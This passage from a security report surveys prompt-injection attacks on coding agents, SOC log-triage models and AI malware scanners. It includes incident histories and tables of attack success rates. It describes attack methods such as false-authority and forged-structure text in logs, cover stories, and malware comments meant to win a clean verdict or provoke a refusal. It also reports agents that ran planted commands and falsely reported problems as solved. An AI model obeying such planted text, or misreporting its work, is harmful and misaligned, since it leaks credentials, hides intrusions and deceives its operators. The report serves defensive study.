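In July 2025 an attacker added a destructive prompt to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with overly broad permissions, which the attacker used to add code to the assistant's public source code repository. Amazon included that code in version 1.84.0. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the prompt told an AI agent to wipe the user's computer almost to its factory state and delete cloud resources.

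AWS found that the malicious code had reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on their systems. McLaughlin reports in The Information that AWS said no customers lost data. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0.

This was an attack on a released product, and a mistake in the attacker's code seems to have done more to limit the damage than any safeguard. But the attacker did not get in through prompt injection. Someone who can add code to an official release can also add conventional malware, so the hacker's claim to 404 Media that the same access could have caused much more damage is believable. The hacker said the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater".

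Researchers later demonstrated prompt injection against the same assistant. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged findings by the blog Embrace The Red on Q Developer and Kiro, another AWS coding tool (*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, 2025). If a user had a chat open and deliberately accessed a malicious file, certain commands could run without the user's confirmation.

### Software pipelines: code-review agents

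On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, outsiders can usually file an "issue" (a bug report or request) or open a "pull request" (a proposed change to the code). A service called GitHub Actions can start an AI agent whenever either arrives, and the agent then reads a stranger's text while it has the project's credentials.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three such agents. The details come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

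| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What the attacker could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Run commands and make the agent publish credentials in a comment or log | Paid $100, blocked one tool and updated its security documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | Make the agent publish its own API key | Paid $1,337 and added instructions to the system prompt |
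| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | Steal credentials despite three additional layers of protection | Paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation |

The Copilot attack needed a developer to assign the issue to the agent, while the other two could start automatically. All three sent the stolen credentials out through GitHub itself. An agent that reviews code publicly on GitHub has to be able to post there, so blocking its access to unfamiliar websites doesn't prevent this kind of leak.

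Guan told SecurityWeek that neither Anthropic's nor Google's fix addressed the underlying problem. Anthropic's reviewer still had tools that it didn't need for a security review, and Google's agent kept all its tools. But Guan hadn't tried a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so the claim that the attack would still work with different wording is a prediction. None of the vendors published a security advisory, which makes attacks harder to count.

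Isbarov and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks by running real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. They tried 11 attack scenarios on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and found at least one high-severity weakness for each provider. The most serious attacks used the files that store a project's standing instructions for coding agents. An outsider could include such a file in a pull request, and the agent would load it as the operator's instructions before reviewing the change. Some attacks exposed credentials, while others caused the agent to miss malicious code.

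One of the stolen credentials was an access token that GitHub's standard step for copying a repository had written to a settings file. An operator who listed only the documents given to the agent would have missed it. AgentDojo, the simulated test mentioned earlier, also missed it, and classed 10 of the 14 attacks that succeeded on GitHub as failures. To find out what an agent can read, the operator has to inspect the machine where the agent runs.

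These experiments covered workflows that start without human approval. Isbarov and colleagues had changed the trigger of the Gemini workflow so that pull requests from outsiders could reach its secrets. In September 2026 they found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. These counts indicate wide use but do not measure how many projects run the vulnerable configurations.

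### From demonstration to attack

An attack on Cline, which makes a coding assistant, affected the company's users. Cline used a Claude-based agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown attacker exploited this agent through prompt injection. The attacker then corrupted files that GitHub Actions stores for reuse, and so obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software.

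On 17 February 2026 the attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without the user's consent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline said that OpenClaw wasn't malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. But the attacker was able to install software with full access to users' systems, and could have installed something more harmful.

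Cline revoked the publishing token the same day. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline also removed the issue-sorting workflow and stopped using long-lived tokens to publish its software. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* found that the attacker had reused a researcher's test attack, which was publicly visible before the researcher announced it. Attackers can therefore quickly turn a harmless demonstration into a real attack.

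Other people have tried similar attacks, though an attempt doesn't show that anybody was harmed. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports 43 attacks hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for some other purpose, such as promoting the attacker's projects, and eight to forge the agent's verdict. One of the forgery attempts, aimed at a Microsoft project, was disguised as an internal note that the issue had already passed review.

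Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 items to five current models. Each model played the targeted agent with simulated tools, so its requests were never carried out. Four models never followed the hidden instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, was the smallest and fastest, and it followed eight of the 43, including four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict. A small, fast model is a natural choice for an agent that has to run on every new issue. Each model gave only one response per item, and the test used approximations of the real projects' prompts, so we can't tell from it whether any of the original targets obeyed.

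### When a manipulated answer costs little

Many deployments have no private data and no power to change anything. A museum's chatbot might have access only to the opening hours and the exhibition guide. If a visitor gets it to write a rude poem, the museum loses a fraction of a penny in computing costs and perhaps suffers some embarrassment. Microsoft says that the purpose of giving a model any text is to influence its output, and that many injections have no effect on security. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it does affect security, for example through stolen data or an unintended action.

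This is a good reason not to give every chatbot the defences of a banking system, but it applies best when the person manipulating the model is the only one who sees the answer. A stranger's text that changes what the museum's other visitors read could send them to a fraudulent ticket site. The argument is also weak where the answer is itself the valuable decision, as with the CV screener or a model that analyses security logs and files.

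"Read-only" is not a reliable sign of low risk either. EchoLeak worked without changing a single file.

### One assistant with growing access

The table shows how the worst outcome for the furniture shop's support assistant changes as the shop adds permissions. The example assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and that the surrounding software makes only the checks listed. Each row includes the permissions from the rows above.

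| Access | What it can read | What it can change | Where it can send information | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, own orders | Help articles, public reviews and the signed-in customer's orders | Nothing | To that customer | A planted review makes the assistant send a customer to a fraudulent payment page |
| Read-only, all orders | Every customer's orders | Nothing | To whoever is chatting | Someone collects other customers' names, addresses and purchases by asking for them |
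| Refunds added | The same | Any payment, up to the full price | The same | Customers get their money back and keep the furniture |
| Email added | The same | The same | To any address | A planted review makes the assistant email customer records to a stranger, or send customers fraudulent payment requests from the shop's address |

Both read-only versions can only display text, but the second creates a serious privacy risk. When the attacker is the person chatting, they can read private data directly in the answer and don't need a hidden image or a special tool to extract it.

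The refund tool puts the shop's own money at risk, and attackers can keep trying. If each conversation has an independent probability p of producing an improper refund, the chance of at least one in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds in 2% of conversations, an attacker who tries it in 50 conversations has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Each success could cost a shop £900 if the assistant refunds a £900 sofa, or £50 if the payment software blocks refunds above that amount.

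If the assistant can send email, a thief can steal customer records without ever talking to it. The thief can plant instructions in a review and wait for the assistant to read them while helping somebody else. Without email, the thief would have to be in the conversation to receive the records. Fraudulent messages from the assistant would also be unusually convincing, because they could mention the customer's real order and, as Microsoft points out, messages sent this way pass the standard checks for forged senders. If the assistant first issued a real refund, a follow-up email asking the customer to "confirm" a card number would look like part of the same transaction.

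## Using a model on security logs that attackers help to write

The furniture shop could stop its assistant from reading product reviews and lose little, but a SOC needs its model to read what attackers write, because that text is often evidence. When an intruder probes a web server, the server records the address requested, the name given for the visiting software and any data sent. When someone guesses passwords, the log keeps each username they tried. The attacker chooses all of these values, so they can put a message to the model in the same request as the attack.

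Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, contrast planting text in logs with planting it on a web page, where the attacker has to hope that an assistant will retrieve the page. Logging software stores an intruder's text automatically. If a detection rule then flags the request, the alert can carry the text to the model, so good detection may help to deliver it. Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster from Microsoft at the DEF CON 34 security conference, argues that a triage verdict is only as sound as the evidence behind it, and that attackers write much of the evidence a triage agent reads.

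### From a logged event to an analyst's screen

A typical system works in five steps:

1. A server, laptop or network device records an event and sends the record to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores an organisation's logs in one place.
2. The SIEM splits the record into named fields, and may shorten or reformat them.
3. Detection rules look for suspicious events or combinations of events and raise alerts.
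4. Other software puts an alert, some of the events behind it and the SOC's instructions into the model's context.
5. The model returns a label, a summary or a recommended response. An agent may also run commands.

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, place one trust boundary where outside data enters the SIEM and another, which they consider the most critical, where alerts enter the model's context. They also describe a less direct attack through the outside databases that many SIEMs use to look up suspicious addresses. Some of these databases accept public contributions, so an attacker can put instructions in an entry, where they stay until an ordinary event triggers a lookup.

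Few events reach the model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports 422,509 events a day in a simulated company network. These produced 4,732 detector signals, which the software combined into 85 alerts for the model. Text that an attacker plants in an unremarkable event may therefore never reach a triage model. But the text stays in storage, and a model could still read it if an analyst later asks it to search the logs.

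Some fields also lose text on the way when they are shortened or reformatted. In *Poisoning the SOC*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive entry into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each field reached the agents built on the SIEM and changed what they did. The possible results include missed detections, investigations of decoys, agents that can't finish their analysis and tool calls chosen by the attacker. A SOC can run the same kind of trace on its own system by sending a harmless, recognisable string through each field and checking where it comes out.

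Running such a trace is safer than relying on the documentation. The security company LevelBlue examined the event that Windows records when a logon fails. Anyone who can reach the machine can trigger this event without a valid password. According to the documentation LevelBlue's tester found, a username could have at most 20 characters, but the log kept all 120 that the tester entered, and another 120 in the domain name field.

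The tester planted instructions in both fields and gave the event to a model acting as a SOC assistant. The model's summary named a payroll computer as the source of the failed logon and gave a false network address. It then advised the analyst to review that address for malicious activity. The real values were still in the log, but an analyst who trusted the summary would have first investigated the wrong machine.

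This was a single demonstration on an unnamed model, with a short system prompt that gave no warning about planted text, so it does not show how often the attack works. LevelBlue reported the long fields to Microsoft, which decided they did not need an immediate fix. That is defensible, because an accurate log has to record what people typed. The false summary arose later, when a model treated the record as an instruction.

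### Hiding an attack from a label or a summary

Pandey and Bhujang measured the effect on a model that reads logs but can't act. They generated 200 synthetic log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of every malicious entry. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. They counted the planted text as successful if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, left out or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

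There were four kinds of planted text: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, forged structure that imitated the end of the log or a finished verdict, and instructions made to look encoded. Combining these with four levels of defence and three tasks gave 48 conditions.

Direct orders never changed a label, and the text made to look encoded failed at every task. These failures are a useful baseline, because they show that gpt-4o-mini could recognise the malicious entries when the planted text had no effect. False authority and forged structure did much better:

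| Task | Planted text | Plain prompt | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspicious words removed | Marked, with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
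| Response | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Marking the fields and telling the model not to trust them cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%. Across all 48 conditions, the average attack success rate was 26.6% with the plain prompt, 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with word removal and 11.8% with fixed answers.

These averages understate the risk, because half of the conditions used kinds of text that almost never worked, which a real attacker would drop. For false authority and forged structure alone, average success was about 51% with the plain prompt and 24% with fixed answers.

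Summaries were the weakest point. With the plain prompt, forged structure succeeded in 96% of them. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None explicitly called the event benign, so a monitoring program that searched only for wrong labels would have missed them all.

The study tested one small model on synthetic logs. Real logs contain truncated text and vendor-specific fields, which could help or hinder an attacker. Pandey and Bhujang also didn't let the attacker revise the text after seeing the model's answers. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the margin of error for the main results is about seven to nine percentage points, so large differences in the table are more reliable than small ones.

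The researchers also built a simple simulator based on earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would make the model label 92% of malicious entries benign with the plain prompt, but the real figure was 0%. A SOC that tests its system only with the best-known attacks from older papers could therefore conclude that the system is safe.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found much higher success rates, averaging 83.4% and reaching 88.2%. They tested three production models on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's answer.

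They also split planted text across several log entries, so a filter checking one entry at a time would not catch the whole message. The model could still put the pieces together, and these attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. Filters therefore have to check the combined text that enters the model's context.

With input filtering, stronger prompts and output checks combined, 8.4% of attacks still worked. Karanjai and colleagues call this a 90.4% reduction, which fits a fall from the 88.2% peak better than one from the 83.4% average. That average can't be compared directly with Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6%, because the models and the attackers' goals differed and the 26.6% includes the two kinds of text that hardly worked.

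### Agents that act on what they read

An analyst misled by a wrong summary may still notice the error, but the risk is greater when the model can run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults from cloud logs and can then repair them. An ordinary user can often get text into such logs by entering input that makes an application fail, because error messages tend to repeat that input.

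Shah prepared 42 test items, 32 containing attacks and 10 harmless. The items imitated five kinds of cloud record, and Shah placed them among realistic log entries. With each version of the system prompt, each of eight models received every item five times, or 160 attack trials per model. The test software intercepted the agents' commands before they could run.

The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one. The first version of the prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, while the second required it to report its findings without fixing anything. The last column uses the first version and counts dangerous commands of any kind on the harmless items.

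| Model | Planted command, agent may fix | Planted command, agent told only to report | Any dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
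| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agent only to report made a large difference, but Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials. The agent had tools that could do damage, and with read-only tools it couldn't have run the command.

Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless logs, so an operator would have reason not to let it repair anything even if nobody were attacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the planted text probably influenced it. The equivalent figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 15.6% and 18%, so there is no sign that the attacks made it more dangerous overall.

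Noticing an attack didn't guarantee a safe response either. Sonnet detected the planted text in 72% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one item as suspicious and removed the most obviously malicious part, but still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

Commercial filters caught almost none of the attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack items and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, and wrongly flagged a harmless item. The AWS filter did not inspect tool results, where the planted text was. When Shah removed the surrounding log format, the filters detected the same text, so they had evidently been trained to recognise attacks in a different setting.

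Gazani and colleagues had better results with filters, but they tested only 20 poisoned alerts. A filter that searched for known patterns caught three, while a language model prompted to look for attacks caught 18. Most of Gazani's attacks gave the model explicit orders, whereas many of Shah's looked like ordinary repair instructions.

Shah's agents could run any command, so the rates are an upper limit for agents with fewer powers. But Shah used the same texts against every model and did not revise them after a refusal, so a persistent attacker could succeed more often.

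Yusuke Nakajima of NTT DATA tested agents that investigate computers after a break-in, and described the work in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026. The agents used Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from an organisation's computers and can also run commands on them. The attacker already controlled one Windows computer and planted text in its list of scheduled tasks, where an investigator would normally look for signs of an intruder. The text made it harder to distinguish the collected data from the agent's instructions.

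Nakajima showed that an attacker could make the agent report that it had found no threat, flag a legitimate Windows task as malicious, or use Velociraptor on the attacker's behalf. In the last case, the agent ran the attacker's program with higher privileges and spread the attack to a connected Linux machine. According to Nakajima, giving the agent an investigator's account instead of an administrator's blocks these actions but doesn't prevent the false reports.

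The measurements cover only the first result, in which the agent hides the threat. Nakajima gave four models the same investigation with four differently worded requests, and ran each combination 50 times, for 800 trials in all:

| Request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps and a set format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise request | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
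| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

Changing the analyst's wording took Qwen3 from resisting every attack to failing almost every time. A SOC can therefore reduce its risk by writing standard requests for analysts to use. Results of zero successful attacks in 50 trials still leave some doubt, because an attack that works 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all 50.

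A blocked attack can still do harm if an AI agent later reads the log entry. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a DEF CON demonstration by Tenet, a company that sells protection against misbehaving agents. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log entry, pointed the organisation's web domain to an address the attacker controlled and reported the problem as solved.

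Tenet reported that this worked nine times out of ten. In a separate lab test, it had one AI agent attack another, using each refusal to find wording that the target might accept, until the attack succeeded. Shah's tests used fixed texts, so they couldn't measure the effect of such repeated revision.

### Why a fixed answer format worked in one study and not in another

Nakajima recommends making the agent answer in a strict format, because attack success rates were between 0% and 12% when the request required one. In Pandey and Bhujang's test with fixed answers, however, attacks that claimed false authority succeeded 33% of the time, more than twice the rate with marked fields alone. The two studies used the format in different ways, and their attackers had different goals.

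Nakajima put the format in the request, along with fixed steps and a list of suspicious signs to look for. The planted text contained an instruction to write a specific sentence saying that the scan had found no threat, but the format had no place for that sentence. The format did have a field for marking the computer as not suspicious, but the planted text contained no instruction to do that. The low rates therefore show that the request as a whole protected against this one instruction, but they do not isolate the effect of the format.

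Pandey and Bhujang applied the format after the model had answered, by reducing its answer to one of a few permitted forms. By then the model had read the false claim of authority. The attacker's preferred answer, "benign", was also one of the permitted labels.

Pandey and Bhujang point out that the false claim still reached the model, unlike when they removed suspicious words. This explains why the format failed to stop the attack, but not why success rose from 15% to 33%, because the claim also reached the model in the condition with marked fields alone. Converting longer answers into fixed labels may have caused part of the rise.

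In a third study, *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) required a strict format from the start and asked for a severity label, so an attacker could succeed by getting the model to choose a permitted but wrong label. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B. Depending on the model, 27 to 56% of poisoned cases received the wrong label, though some of those would have been wrong without the planted text. The attack changed 19 to 25% of all labels from right to wrong.

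| | Nakajima | Pandey and Bhujang | Dai and Guerra-Manzanares |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the format applied | In the request, with fixed steps | After the model had answered | In the request |
| What the attacker wanted | A particular sentence | The label "benign" | A wrong severity label |
| Did the format allow it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | 0–12% success | 33% success with false authority | 19–25% of labels changed from right to wrong |

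A strict output format can stop a model from adding a false explanation or an unapproved action, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right option. A SOC that uses such a format should test attacks that try to make the model give each permitted answer, especially the one that closes an alert.

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares got much better results by letting ordinary code override the label. If the evidence contained certain signs, such as the misuse of a privileged account, the code set the severity. With this change and some cleaning of the evidence, the attack changed between 2 and 6% of labels. But the rules were written by hand for known situations and would miss an attack that nobody had foreseen.

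Removing suspicious text without such a rule made results worse for all four models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the share of wrong labels rose from 53% to 73%. The text a filter removes from a log may be part of the evidence. This problem was clearer when the models had to list indicators of compromise, which are details such as malicious web addresses that help a team find the same attack elsewhere. A broad filter meant for summaries left the models with 51 to 75% of the indicators, compared with 94 to 98% under a method that preserved them.

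### Newer models and believable cover stories

The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems because several of the tested models are old. GPT-4o, gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the four models Nakajima tested date from 2025. In Shah's study, the highest success rates came mostly from older models, while the two Claude models from 2026 had the lowest.

Canale's November 2026 tests, which included Gemini 4, used a simulated network based on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. Planted instructions no longer worked on Gemini 4. In a comparison of the same cases with and without them, the instructions didn't cause the model to close any cases.

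Canale then tried cover stories, which contain no instructions. The attacker wrote a believable innocent explanation into fields that an intruder would normally control, checked whether the model closed the alert, and tried again if it didn't. Gemini 4 had already closed four of 28 attack cases without any planted text. Cover stories led it to close four of the other 24 (17%) on the first attempt and no more in the next three. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, closed 22% of the cases it hadn't already closed after one attempt and 56% within eight.

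The numbers for Gemini 4 are small, and a real intruder may not be able to see the model's verdict. But cover stories, a form of evasion, are a harder problem than planted instructions. A model might learn to ignore every command in a log and still accept a false explanation, because weighing explanations is part of triage. A record of who could have written each field would help the model or an analyst judge the explanation, but wouldn't show whether it was true.

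Canale's best system limited the number of cases the model could decide. Ordinary software sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Of the 127 attacks that the detectors found, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model wrongly dismissed none of the other 25. In a second set of simulations it dismissed four of 23, so the first result was partly luck.

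The attacker who used cover stories tried to hide seven attacks in this system but hid none of them completely. The model closed one alert in each of two attacks, but both attacks had also set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. An intrusion that leaves traces in several systems is harder to explain away than a single suspicious event.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 malicious events

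Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 malicious events that all contain a false claim of authority. At the 68% suppression rate that Pandey and Bhujang measured with a plain prompt, the model labels 680 as benign and leaves 320 for the analysts. At the 15% rate with marked fields, it labels 150 as benign and leaves 850. A change to the prompt therefore recovers 530 events, but a determined attacker can still hide a substantial number.

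These figures assume that the model would otherwise recognise every attack. In practice it also makes mistakes of its own. If it misses a share b without any manipulation, and planted text suppresses a share s of the rest, then

share missed = b + (1 − b) × s

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack. Every existing approach they studied missed at least 40.4% of the alerts related to the attack, which gives an idea of how large b can be. The last column below combines that figure with Pandey and Bhujang's rates, which come from a different test, so it is only an illustration.

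| Suppression rate | Missed, if the model makes no mistakes of its own | Missed, if it already misses 40.4% |
|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 0 | 404 |
| 15% | 150 | 493 |
| 68% | 680 | 809 |

The model's ordinary mistakes can matter more than the attack. Tsegai and colleagues reduced their model's rate of such mistakes to 3.1% with a system that challenges each proposed decision, then checks both the decision and the challenge against the evidence. The system passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts. With b at 3.1% and s at 15%, the SOC would miss about 176 of the 1,000 events, most of them because of manipulation.

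A missed event is not always a missed intrusion, because one intruder usually causes several events. If an intrusion produces k events and the model judges each one independently, the chance that it suppresses them all is

sᵏ

If the model judged each event independently, the chance of it suppressing all five would be about 15% at a suppression rate of 68%, and less than 0.01% at a rate of 15%. But the judgements are unlikely to be independent, because the attacker may use the same text each time, and text that misled the model once may well mislead it again. In the worst case, the model suppresses either all five events or none, so the risk stays at 68% or 15%. A SOC gains more protection if some of its detection doesn't depend on the model or on fields that the intruder can write.

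The loss also depends on what the label "benign" does to an alert. If it closes the alert automatically, nobody reads the 680 suppressed events. If it only moves them down the queue, analysts may find them later, perhaps after the intruder has finished. Most of the SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) wanted people to verify a model's output before it took effect, and one described experienced colleagues checking the output by hand.

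Checking all of the model's output would use up the time it was supposed to save, so a SOC has to choose what to check. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support any benign verdict, and treating its output as advice when an alert is serious. The reviewer then needs to see the original event. In LevelBlue's demonstration, the summary was consistent and sensible, and only the log entry showed that the logon had come from another machine.

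## Using a model to scan malware and third-party code

Security teams use language models to examine suspicious programs and to check other people's code before developers install it. Models are good at this because they can often work out what deliberately confusing code does and explain it in plain English. But they also read everything else in the file, including text that has no effect on the program. The author of a malicious program controls all of that text, whereas an intruder can write only a few fields of a log entry.

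### How a scanner turns a file into text

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that developers add to their own software. Most JavaScript and Python packages contain readable source code, so a scanner can put a file into the model's context after its own instructions. The file may include comments, which are notes for human readers. The computer skips these when it runs the code, but they are still part of the model's input.

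Compiled programs, such as most Windows applications, consist mainly of machine code and are usually too large to fit in a model's context. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, describe the common solution, in which ordinary software extracts selected evidence and passes it to the model:

- general details of the file, such as its version number and build date
- the names and sizes of its sections
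- the operating-system functions it uses, for example to record the screen
- its strings, meaning any readable text inside it

The model returns a verdict, a confidence score and a short explanation.

A program's author can put any company name, version number or date in the file and add strings that the program never uses. This changes what the model reads without changing what the program does. The list of functions is harder to fake because the program needs those functions to work, although the author can keep some of them off the list.

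Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which a model operates the analyst's tools through MCP, sometimes with permission to run commands. A malicious file could then make the model take actions as well as give a wrong verdict.

An author who expects a model to read a file may want the model to declare the file clean, give no verdict, or accept a false but plausible explanation of what the program does. Older evasion methods, such as encryption, hide a program's contents from the analyst, but text aimed at a model has to be readable when it reaches the model. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) concludes that defenders can therefore always detect such text.

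### Asking for a clean verdict

The earliest case in Fetterman's collection, which starts in January 2025, is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI models that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Nothing in the script generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four different attackers. This shows that attackers thought the comment was worth copying, but copying takes no effort, so the reuse isn't evidence that the comment worked.

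Check Point Research published the first description of such an attempt in June 2025. Someone in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products. The program contained a string written to make a model forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the string and continued the analysis.

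Skynet looked unfinished. It collected private files but only printed them on the infected computer's screen, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point Research could only guess why the author had included the string. This one clumsy attempt did not fool two models, but that is little evidence of whether better attempts would fail or weaker models would resist.

In late 2025 the security company Koi found a similar string in a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, was disguised as an extension of a popular tool for checking code. When installed, it copied the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. In the string, which no part of the program used, the attacker claimed that the code was legitimate and had passed testing.

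Koi says it doesn't know whether the string ever fooled a scanner. After an open-source security project flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, the package survived because npm didn't remove that version or the later ones, and vulnerability databases listed only 1.1.6. The package had nearly 17,000 downloads by the time Koi wrote about it. The string may even have hurt the attacker, because Koi's scanner looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools and flagged the package for containing one.

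Fetterman reports that, with text of this general kind, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. An attacker could not depend on that rate, but it is far too high for a defender who lets a model decide whether a package is safe to install.

### Provoking a refusal

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) traces it from September 2025 through several waves, each using new methods. Its makers published the source code on 12 May 2026, so other people may be responsible for the later waves.

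One of those waves, known as Hades, reached PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, in early June 2026. The malicious file began with a long comment, followed by the scrambled code of the worm. Researchers interpreted the comment in different ways:

- Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes fake system instructions together with content on forbidden subjects, apparently meant to make a model refuse to continue. According to SC Media, the text asks for help with producing biological and nuclear weapons.
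- StepSecurity (2026) describes an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.
- JFrog (2026), writing about a variant in four packages, describes a jailbreak aimed at AI coding assistants, which may load the file automatically when a developer opens an infected project.

The researchers may have looked at different versions of the comment or emphasised different parts of the same one. Either way, a scanner has to withstand both orders to approve the file and text meant to provoke a refusal.

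None of these reports shows that the comment got a package past a real scanner. Socket's AI scanner caught one of the malicious packages, but that package lacked the file with the comment, so the detection isn't evidence that the comment fails. Socket says the comment is "not a magical bypass", because conventional checks for scrambled code and suspicious behaviour still work. It expects trouble mainly in systems that give the beginning of a file to a model first and don't clearly mark it as untrusted.

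Attackers have also used this method outside package registries. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon, while the code downloaded further malware. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences, but doesn't report that the comment stopped such a system from working.

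An attacker can also try to prevent a verdict without mentioning anything forbidden. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program for Apple computers that steals browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. It contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, insufficient memory, a full disk and repeated failures. The messages imitate the formatting that a scanner's software might use to separate its own instructions from the file. A model that treated them as real signs of a failed session might stop its analysis early or leave out part of the file.

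SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiments with logs, text that imitated the surrounding structure often distorted a model's summary. This makes the approach plausible, but Gaslight's version remains unproven. No conventional scanner on VirusTotal had detected the program by 23 June 2026, a month after someone uploaded it. Apple's built-in protection recognised it, but with a rule that matched only that exact file.

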